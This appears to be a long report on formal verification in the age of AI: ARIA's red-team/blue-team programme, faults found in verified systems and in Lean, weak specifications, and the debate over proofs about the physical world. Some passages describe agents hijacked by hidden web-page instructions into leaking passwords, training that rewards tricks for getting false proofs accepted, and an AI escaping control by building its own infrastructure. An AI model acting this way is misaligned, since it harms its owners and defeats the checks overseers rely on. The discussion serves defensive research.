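ARIA's call, which opened on 20 May 2026, offered £20 million. It asked for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent "red team" to attack it. The work was to start on 1 September 2026 and finish at the end of November 2027, in cycles of eight weeks:

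1. For six weeks, each blue team builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model, which describes what an attacker can do.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break every component. It has been able to watch the work from the start, and it reports successful and unsuccessful attacks.
3. For one week, the blue teams study the reports and choose their next targets with ARIA.

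Short cycles suit a field in which plans can go out of date within months. If a new AI model makes proofs much easier, a team can choose a harder target in its next cycle instead of finishing an easy one. But six weeks may be too short to work out what a complicated component should do, so teams might prefer specifications they can finish quickly. ARIA tries to prevent this by approving every target and encouraging teams to choose targets that build on one another.

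The budget shows how heavily ARIA relies on AI. ARIA expects most blue teams to have two to four people and to contribute 2.5 to 5 person-years over the whole project, compared with its figure of 27 person-years for verifying seL4. It also expects each team to spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles that would be up to £1.4 million, or about half of a typical award.

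The red team has less time for each attack than the HACMS attackers, who had six weeks. But it returns every cycle, can prepare while the blue teams work, and is expected to use AI itself. ARIA wants it to test the whole argument for a component's security, including the specification and the assumptions. The red team works under a separate service contract, and no organisation can serve on both the red and blue teams.

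### Six example targets

The call's appendix describes six possible targets in enough detail to show what ARIA considers a well-defined project. Applicants were free to propose others.

| Target | What the team would prove | What the proof would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for WireGuard, which creates private networks over the internet | Only authorised devices can find and reach each other, even after permissions change | WireGuard's encrypted connections; the system that issues identities |
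| The exposed part of an SSH server, used for remote logins | No message can corrupt memory or open a session without valid authentication | Cryptographic functions; the operating-system kernel |
| A server for TLS 1.3, which secures web connections | The server follows the standard, and attackers can't force it to use weaker settings | Cryptographic functions; the operating system and hardware |
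| An output filter for AI systems | Every output passes through the required checks, in order | The quality of the checks |
| The core of a proof checker | If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms | The logic it implements |
| A runtime that contains AI agents | An agent can use only the files, tools and connections it has permission for | Sensible choices about permissions |

The WireGuard example depends on an invariant, which is that the network's connections always match its access policy. Suppose an engineer's laptop has permission to connect to a pump controller but an office printer does not. The control software gives the laptop and the pump controller each other's keys and addresses, and gives the printer neither. If the engineer leaves the company, the software must remove the laptop's access to the pump controller. The team would prove that the connections match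 the policy at the start, and that every operation, such as adding a device, replacing a key or withdrawing permission, keeps them matched. Other researchers have already verified parts of WireGuard's encryption, but ARIA says most of the practical risk is in the unverified control software.

The appendix describes increasingly ambitious goals for SSH. A team would begin with the code that reads incoming messages and decides whether a user has logged in. It could then add the code that lets several sessions share one connection, and finally build a complete server that administrators could install in place of their existing one. The proof has to cover interruptions as well as messages, because an operating system can interrupt a program halfway through a task and leave its memory in a dangerous state. The regreSSHion flaw, which affected SSH servers in 2024, was of this kind.

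Several examples reuse verified software from the 2010s. The SSH and TLS proofs could rely on HACL*, the cryptographic library that Mozilla added to Firefox, and the runtime for AI agents could build on seL4. This is good evidence that verified components stay useful, since a team can build on an old proof without repeating the work.

The two AI examples are the closest to ARIA's original aims, but they offer weaker guarantees. The output filter guarantees only that every message, tool call or command goes through the required checks, whereas a gatekeeper guarantees that an action is safe. If one of those checks fails to recognise a dangerous command, the filter will release it even though the proof is correct.

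The runtime is designed on the assumption that an agent may turn against its owner, perhaps because a web page contains hidden instructions. An agent can use only the things for which it holds an unforgeable token. An agent with tokens only for a calendar and a weather service can't email a company's passwords to an attacker, because it can't read the password file or send email. An agent that needs access to both the password file and email for its job could still send the passwords. This protection can be useful without a theory of the agent's goals, but it weakens as people give agents wider permissions.

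The proof-checker example addresses a risk that grows as AI systems write more proofs. Training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards any trick that gets a false one accepted. Researchers have verified a checker called Candle down to machine code, but it uses a simpler logic than Lean or Rocq. Extending that work to Lean without making the checker too slow would benefit nearly everyone who uses AI to write proofs.

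### How ARIA will judge the teams

ARIA will assess components by judgement rather than against numerical targets. It will consider whether a component protects something important, whether the specification is precise and complete, how realistic the threat model is and how strong the proof is. It will also consider how well the component survives attack, whether it is fast and easy to maintain, and whether AI let the team do something it couldn't otherwise have done.

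ARIA calls adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users the programme's "ultimate test of success". It therefore asks applicants for a believable route to adoption, such as getting their code accepted into a widely used project, working with an operator or starting a company. It also promises introductions to critical infrastructure operators, who can say whether a specification describes what they need.

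Each team must publish its specifications and proofs but keeps ownership of its software. If a team takes no steps to sell or deploy the software within 12 months of the project's end, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. Publication helps outsiders find weak specifications, and the 12-month rule makes good components less likely to be lost when the grant ends.

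The criteria are more demanding than those for the platform teams, whose reviewers belonged to the same programme, because a hired attacker has a reason to find faults and an operator that installs a component relies on it. But the grants don't end until November 2027, and infrastructure operators are slow to replace equipment. By then, ARIA may have plenty of evidence about proofs and attacks and still not know whether many people will use the results.

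### The eight projects

By December 2026 ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, more than the call had offered and over a third of the programme's budget. Its programme page describes two of the targets in general terms, as containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. It doesn't name the teams or give the exact properties they intend to prove. The page also mentions hardware, whereas the call asked for software components.

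The call's runtime example suggests one way to contain an AI agent, although the funded team may have chosen another. Any company that lets agents read private files or run programs could use such a runtime. Android offers a simpler way to reach many users, because one change to shared code can reach many devices through ordinary updates. Google has already used verified cryptographic code in Android, where people can use it without knowing it is verified.

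If the work began on time, the first cycle ended in late October and the red team's second week of attacks was due to start on 8 December. The programme page gives no results from the first cycle. The results would be most useful if ARIA published the failed proofs and successful attacks as well as the components that survived, because readers couldn't tell from successes alone how often the method works.

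Eight projects could also strain the red team. ARIA had told applicants for the red-team contract to expect three to five blue teams at once. If all eight are blue teams, the red team has to attack eight systems in one week unless ARIA has expanded the contract or staggered the work.

More teams may join in a later round. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, lists a 31 October deadline for that round and a 30 November decision date. According to ARIA's funding page, applications remain open, but a round may end without any awards.

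### The Beneficial AI Foundation and Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation's project to verify Signal's protocol and code concerns software that already has a large number of users.

The protocol specifies which messages two phones exchange, which keys they create and when they replace them. A proof about the protocol might show that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read last month's messages. Such a proof usually assumes that the underlying cryptographic functions are secure. A proof about the code shows that the program follows the protocol, for example by deleting an old key when it should. Users need both proofs because a flaw in either the protocol or the code can expose their messages.

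Google DeepMind has since verified part of the design. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a news report that DeepMind researchers used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to prove a number of the protocol's main security guarantees in four weeks. They found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. They also tried the system on older versions with known flaws that Signal had fixed long before. The system identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification.

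The test on old versions is valuable because it checks the specification as well as the proofs. If the researchers had written requirements so weak that almost any protocol met them, the faulty versions would probably have passed too. Other teams could run the same kind of test on any software with known past flaws, such as SSH and TLS.

DeepMind's four-week project supports Dalrymple's prediction that AI companies would develop these abilities without ARIA. It also gives the Beneficial AI Foundation less reason to focus on finding proofs and more reason to focus on writing good specifications and connecting them to the code people run. The foundation's tools for listing gaps and unproved assumptions could help with this.

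Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages all use the protocol, so a proof about it benefits all of them to the extent that they follow the same design. A proof about Signal's code covers only the apps that run that code.

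## What a proof leaves out: faults and gaps found in verified systems, 2011 to 2026

A proof rules out faults only in the part of a system that it covers. Since at least 2011, researchers have tested verified software for faults that the proofs missed, often by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. They have found almost no faults in the proved code, but many in the specifications, checking tools, and assumptions about networks, disks and memory that surround it. In December 2026, news of weaknesses in widely used cryptography exposed another gap, which is that code can do exactly what its specification requires and still provide no protection.

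### Random tests of a verified compiler

CompCert's proof did not cover the whole compiler, so testers could compare the proved and unproved parts. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from all the others, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

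CompCert also had faults at first. It miscompiled a short function that tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled code returned false because CompCert treated −1 as an unsigned number, which made it very large. This fault and five others like it were in the front end, the early part of the compiler, which the proof did not cover. Partly in response, Leroy extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between number types.

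Two further faults came from a gap in the specification. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor left out the limit on one instruction, which has room for only a 16-bit number, between −32,768 and 32,767. The compiler produced that instruction with −44,432, which the proof allowed because it relied on this description. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so nobody would have run the faulty code.

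About six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the middle part of CompCert, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, reports in *Trust, But Verify* that he later ran another two million random programs through newer versions of CompCert, which compiled none of them incorrectly. Leroy replied that Csmith had still helped him find cases where the compiler stopped with an error. CompCert's theorem allows this because it covers only programs that compile successfully.

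### Sixteen faults in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that it can carry on if one fails. The protocol, the set of rules that keeps the computers consistent, is hard to program correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for faults in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They found 16 faults, none of them in a protocol.

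They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The bug totals aren't comparable, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features. But the proofs covered the protocols, so the absence of known protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence that the proofs worked.

| Source of the fault | Number | Example |
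|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A safety check in a client program tested the wrong variable, so it could never fail |
| Verification tool | 3 | Interrupting the verifier made it report success |
| Assumption about messages | 5 | A client could slip a second command into a request by including a line break |
| Assumption about disks | 3 | A server discarded its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
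| Assumption about size limits | 3 | A computer that had fallen about 2,500 requests behind could stop a healthy one from answering |

The 11 faults from assumptions about messages, disks and size limits were all in Verdi and Chapar, mostly in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no faults of this kind.

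IronFleet's specification had a gap. If a client sends "add 1 to the counter" and the network delivers the message twice, the server should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code handled this correctly, but its specification didn't require it. Researchers changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood it, the consistency standard they were proving didn't include this protection. They added a comment to the code to warn readers. The two groups agreed on what the specification required but disagreed about what its users would expect.

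A more alarming fault in IronFleet's tools let programs pass without being verified. The package included a prover with the wrong supporting files, so the prover crashed on startup. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output before the line about the crash and reported that the program had passed. It would have passed even a program that contained a false statement.

One of Verdi's crashes came from the verified code itself. When a server recovered from a failure, a function listed the requests the server had missed, calling itself again for each one. If there were more than 500,000, the function ran out of memory and the server crashed. The proof showed that the list was correct but did not cover the function's memory use.

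Fonseca and colleagues explain that verified parts are so reliable because developers must make two matching mistakes for a part to break its specification, one in the code and one in the specification or the verifier. In ordinary code, one mistake is enough. This protection depends on the two mistakes being independent, and an AI system that writes both the specification and the code may misunderstand the task in the same way both times. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London who has worked on both proofs and fuzzing, urges special care before letting AI write both specifications and proofs.

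The faults were also concentrated in the interfaces between verified and unverified parts, which typically came to a few hundred lines of code. Tests aimed only at these interfaces detected 13 of the 16 faults. Such tests take much less work than the proofs, so developers have little reason to skip them.

### Faults in Lean and other checkers

The Lean port of zlib, which Claude wrote and proved, has held up similarly. In the experiment behind *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a researcher removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up early, and told Claude to attack it. Over about 19 hours and 105 million runs, the attack found no memory errors in the proved code. This is strong evidence against crashes and memory errors, but fuzzing of this kind gives weaker evidence that the program's output is correct.

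Both faults it did find involved the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proof. A ZIP file's header states how much data follows, and the archive reader used that figure without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

A slightly larger stated size in the header exposed a fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculates this sum in 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If the header gives the size as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and then copies the file's data past the end of that memory. Checking the header would have blocked this attack on the zlib port, but the runtime fault affected every version of Lean up to April 2026, and other programs could trigger it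 in other ways.

The specification of the zlib port has improved since then. The version of the main theorem that the Lean FRO presented in June replaces the fixed one-gibibyte limit with a maximum output size that the user sets. The theorem holds for any input up to that size.

A fault in the proof assistant could do more damage than one in the runtime, because it could cast doubt on the proofs themselves. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The bug let a very short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear with the marks Lean shows for a checked proof. Anthropic's genuine formalisation of the theorem is 13 million lines long, too long for anyone to confirm by reading. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

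One safeguard is to check important proofs with several programs. Lean checks proofs with a small core called the kernel. The Lean FRO lists independent versions of it written in Rust and in Lean itself, and anyone can submit another. A false proof that exploits a mistake in one kernel will probably fail in a kernel that somebody else wrote from scratch.

Fuzzing also finds bugs in the checkers themselves. Donaldson reports that Csmith found 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. His own group tested commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers trust to confirm that two versions of a circuit behave identically. The group's tool, Equifuzz, takes a trivial circuit and generates a complicated one that must behave the same way. When a checker wrongly reports a difference, it often shows the output it computed for the complicated circuit. The researchers then use the same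 checker to try to prove that the circuit produces this wrong output, and sometimes the proof succeeds.

Donaldson nevertheless says he isn't fully convinced that bugs in verification tools pose much danger in practice. He may well be right about honest users, because someone trying to prove a true theorem is unlikely to stumble on the exact input that makes a checker accept a false one. AI systems trained to get proofs accepted are the harder case, which ARIA's proof-checker target addresses. Fonseca and colleagues noted in 2017 that correct tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary.

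### Specifications that an empty list satisfies

If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This mistake is easy to spot with sorting, but experts miss similar ones in other specifications.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example from a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote this specification for input lists a and b and a result r:

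- for every x, if x is in r, then x is in a and x is in b
- no element appears twice in r

Expert reviewers rated the specification "strong", but an empty list satisfies both lines because it contains no element that could violate them. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in the first line fixes this by requiring every shared element to appear in the result.

Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, argues that mistakes like this are now the main obstacle to reliable software. Tools for checking code against a specification have existed for decades, but most software has no formal specification, and only the user knows what it should contain. A request to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or removing every number that appears more than once (1, 3, 4), and a language model will pick one interpretation without confirming it with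 the user.

The VeriContest results support Lahiri, because GPT-5.5 did much worse at specifications than at code, and proofs have since become routine on that benchmark. His article partly argues for funding his own field, but its central claim doesn't depend on his group's work.

### Ways to test a specification

Lahiri proposes scoring a specification before anyone writes the program, using correct and corrupted outputs as VeriContest does. It is sound if it accepts every correct output, and its completeness is the share of corrupted ones that it rejects. Take the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, whose shared elements are 2 and 3, and corrupt the answer in four ways:

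| Output | Original specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (correct) | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 4 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

The original specification is sound on this example but only 50% complete, and the corrected one is 100% complete. Automated measurements of this kind across a whole collection of specifications found five problems that the human reviewers had missed. Experts had labelled three specifications wrongly, and copying errors had made two others inconsistent.

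Even the corrected specification accepts the output 3, 2, which is wrong if the user wanted to keep the original order. Nobody would notice this unless one of the corrupted outputs changed the order.

TiCoder, an interactive tool that Lahiri and colleagues developed, avoids some of this by having the user check example outputs. It generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks whether a particular output is right. In the shared-elements task, it might ask whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The trial was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is large given that users only had to answer a few questions.

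Developers can also test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. If verification still succeeds after someone disables part of the code, either that part is unnecessary or the specification has a gap. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet by making random changes to three functions. On average, the tool needed 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the protection against repeated messages and still passed. Random changes can be slow because the verifier must run again for each attempt. An AI system that understands the code could probably choose better changes.

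Another remedy is to compare a specification with every other source that describes the same thing. Donaldson's group did this with engineers at Google for SPIR-V, a graphics-processor language whose rules about loops and branches had long confused its users. They wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the official text, the test suites, an existing validation tool and the engineers' understanding. Each disagreement exposed a mistake in at least one of them. The official specification now contains the simpler rules they arrived at. The work depended on engineers who knew what the rules were meant to achieve, and few hospitals or water companies employ people with that knowledge of their software.

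Microsoft's work on internet formats has progressed furthest. Lahiri reports that the company's 3DGen system has produced verified code for reading 20 of them, including DNS and parts of TLS. But most published results concern such formats or short, self-contained functions. Lahiri lists software with many interacting parts as an open problem, and so are changes to existing programs, which make up most programming work.

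### When the algorithm itself is weak

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithm, but they said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, are unaffected and that there is no immediate threat to the public.

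A proof that code implements an algorithm correctly offers no protection against a weakness of this kind. A toy cipher shows why. The program shifts each letter of a message m by a secret number k between 0 and 25, and the receiver shifts it back. A developer could prove that, for every m and k,

decrypt(encrypt(m, k), k) = m,

and also that the program never leaks k through its timing. Both theorems would be true, and anyone could still read the message by trying 26 shifts.

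Modern ciphers are far stronger, but confidence in them also comes mostly from years of failed attacks. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving some mathematical problem, but for the public-key schemes in common use, nobody has proved that the problem is hard. According to the statement, a system earns trust through repeated attempts to break it.

If the signature algorithm used by the verified firewall described earlier were broken, an attacker could forge the control room's signatures, and the forgeries would count as valid under the specification. The firewall would pass the forged messages on and the attacker could close the drain, even though the firewall's theorem would still be true. The firewall would still protect against malformed messages, provided that it checked every message's format whether or not the signature was valid.

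This is also an exception to ARIA's argument that a proved system leaves no network attack to find, however capable the attacker's AI. The attacker only sends data, and the code follows its specification throughout. ARIA acknowledges the gap in its example targets, where the proofs for SSH and TLS assume the cryptographic functions are sound. But a buyer told that a product is "formally verified" may not realise that the guarantee depends on that assumption.

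An earlier case shows that the newer mathematics needs testing too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. Neither finding affected systems in use.

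Proof assistants can help confirm such discoveries. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovered the keys. A modest improvement to an attack that is still too slow to run needs a proof instead. Lean can check the proof, but experts often have to confirm that the theorem describes the real cipher and a real attack on it.

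Verified software may have an advantage in the move to the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will have to switch too. New code written in a hurry is likely to contain mistakes. Formal verification suits this code because the standards define its output exactly, and AI systems can now help by writing the proofs.

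Omohundro had warned, in a discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), that nobody knew how vulnerable ordinary cryptography was to powerful AI. He recommended methods that stay secure however much computing power an attacker has. The best known of these needs a secret key as long as all the data it will ever encrypt, so few people use it. The discussion was mostly about whether proofs can give any reliable guarantees about AI systems in the physical world.

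### The dispute over the physical world

A computer program follows rules that people wrote down, but Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete set of rules. Even with one, he says, nobody could collect accurate enough data about a real situation's starting conditions to prove much about what happens next. He concludes that proofs about AI systems in the physical world will at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental.

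Omohundro first replied that physicists do know the laws that govern everyday life. Other commenters answered that knowing them helps less than it seems to, because almost nobody can calculate everyday events from those laws. Engineers instead use separate approximations for each kind of problem, take measurements to fill the gaps, and add generous safety margins for what they can't model.

Omohundro also pointed out that a proof doesn't need to predict every detail. A weight on a spring obeys the equation mẍ = −kx, where x is its distance from the resting point, m its mass and k the spring's stiffness. Its energy, E = ½mẋ² + ½kx², never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from the resting point. If E is 2 joules and k is 100 newtons per metre, the limit is 20 centimetres. Lyapunov and barrier functions work in much the same way. A critic replied that a large neural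 network is very unlikely to have a quantity like this. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems will be hard to predict, but thinks people can still force them to operate within proved limits.

His best example is bridges. The world has about five million, and failures are rare enough to make the news. Engineers follow design rules, and an AI system could prove in Lean that its design follows them too. The proof would be useful, but it would establish only that the design follows the rules, which people trust because of long experience with bridges that stood or fell. The reply therefore works for ordinary engineering, where AI does a familiar job, but not for actions nobody has tried before, which are what worry people most about advanced AI.

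One commenter raised a problem that occurs even in software, where the rules are complete. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But proving that the program never harms anything else on the internet would require a model of everything it might contact, including, for example, an old database server with an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. The problem is much harder if the server is replaced with a human body and the requests with a strand of DNA. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that proofs about DNA would require something like a thousand years' progress in microbiology. Such long forecasts have held up poorly in mathematics, but biology also depends on experiments, which AI can't speed up as easily as proofs.

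Dalrymple and his co-authors answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. This avoids overstating what has been proved, but it may leave nothing useful to prove. If the model allows that any message could crash the old server, no program that sends messages will pass verification. If the model rules that out, the proof depends on an assumption nobody has checked. How many useful actions can be verified with a model between these extremes depends on the application, and nobody has measured it for anything as complicated as a laboratory.

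Tegmark's answer is to change what needs proving. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, he described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as a Python program, and the researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. He called it a toy example. It shows that a proof can cover behaviour a network learned for itself, but avoiding harm, unlike addition, has no perfect specification. Tegmark also argued that the burden of proof should fall on developers. He would make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. If the critics are right that nobody can establish such limits, his rule would in effect ban artificial general intelligence.

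As part of his argument, Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. This result concerns the worst cases, which makes it a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Donaldson observes that searching for proofs is also intractable in general, yet AI systems have become good at it, perhaps because writing a proof is more like programming than solving a deliberately hard puzzle.

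Dickson had also predicted that AI would not dramatically improve the models behind formal verification until it was too late. Omohundro called this the biggest challenge, but cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as someone with a doctorate by 2026. The experts were right about proofs, but there is still little evidence either way about models of the physical world.

In Keystone, a project that ARIA funds under its 2026 cybersecurity call, Donaldson and his partners aim to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A language model's next word is a precise mathematical function of its trained weights and the text so far, so the team can try to prove that a fast, complicated server computes the same function as a simple definition. The team also wants strong guarantees for this service, which many people now depend on and which might leak one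 customer's data to another. Such a proof would not cover whether the model's advice is safe, so a correct server could still deliver dangerous advice.

### Which objections apply to the tools by themselves

Dickson's main objection hardly applies to verified software. A proof about a program that reads network messages needs a correct description of the processor and the operating system, but not a theory of chemistry. Those descriptions can be wrong, as CompCert's was, but people designed the machines and can correct the description when a test exposes a mistake.

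The objection applies to certificates for physical systems. The water tank with the worn valve overflowed far more often than its certificate allowed, and a power grid has many more parts that can wear out. But engineers already rely on a model of the tank to size pumps and set alarms. A certificate uses the same model and adds no assumptions about the physical world. Engineers therefore lose nothing by having one, unless someone uses it to justify removing the overflow pipe.

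Only tools that claim to prevent harm to the rest of the world have to define that harm. ARIA's proposed runtime for AI agents avoids this by listing what an agent may use. The database example still applies to anything on the list, since an agent with permission to contact the old server could crash it without invalidating the proof about the runtime.

Omohundro said he was focused on protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. A commenter replied that this would be a partial solution at best, because an AI system could build its own infrastructure somewhere out of reach. The objection is serious for a plan to control advanced AI, but it doesn't matter to a water company that wants to keep hackers out. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same distinction. He broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

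The difficulty of writing specifications is a problem for every proof tool. If a requirement is missing from the specification, a firewall and a gatekeeper will both pass a proof and then allow something nobody intended. But the firewall's specification is far shorter, and the people who run the pumping station can read it, try to break it and add what is missing.
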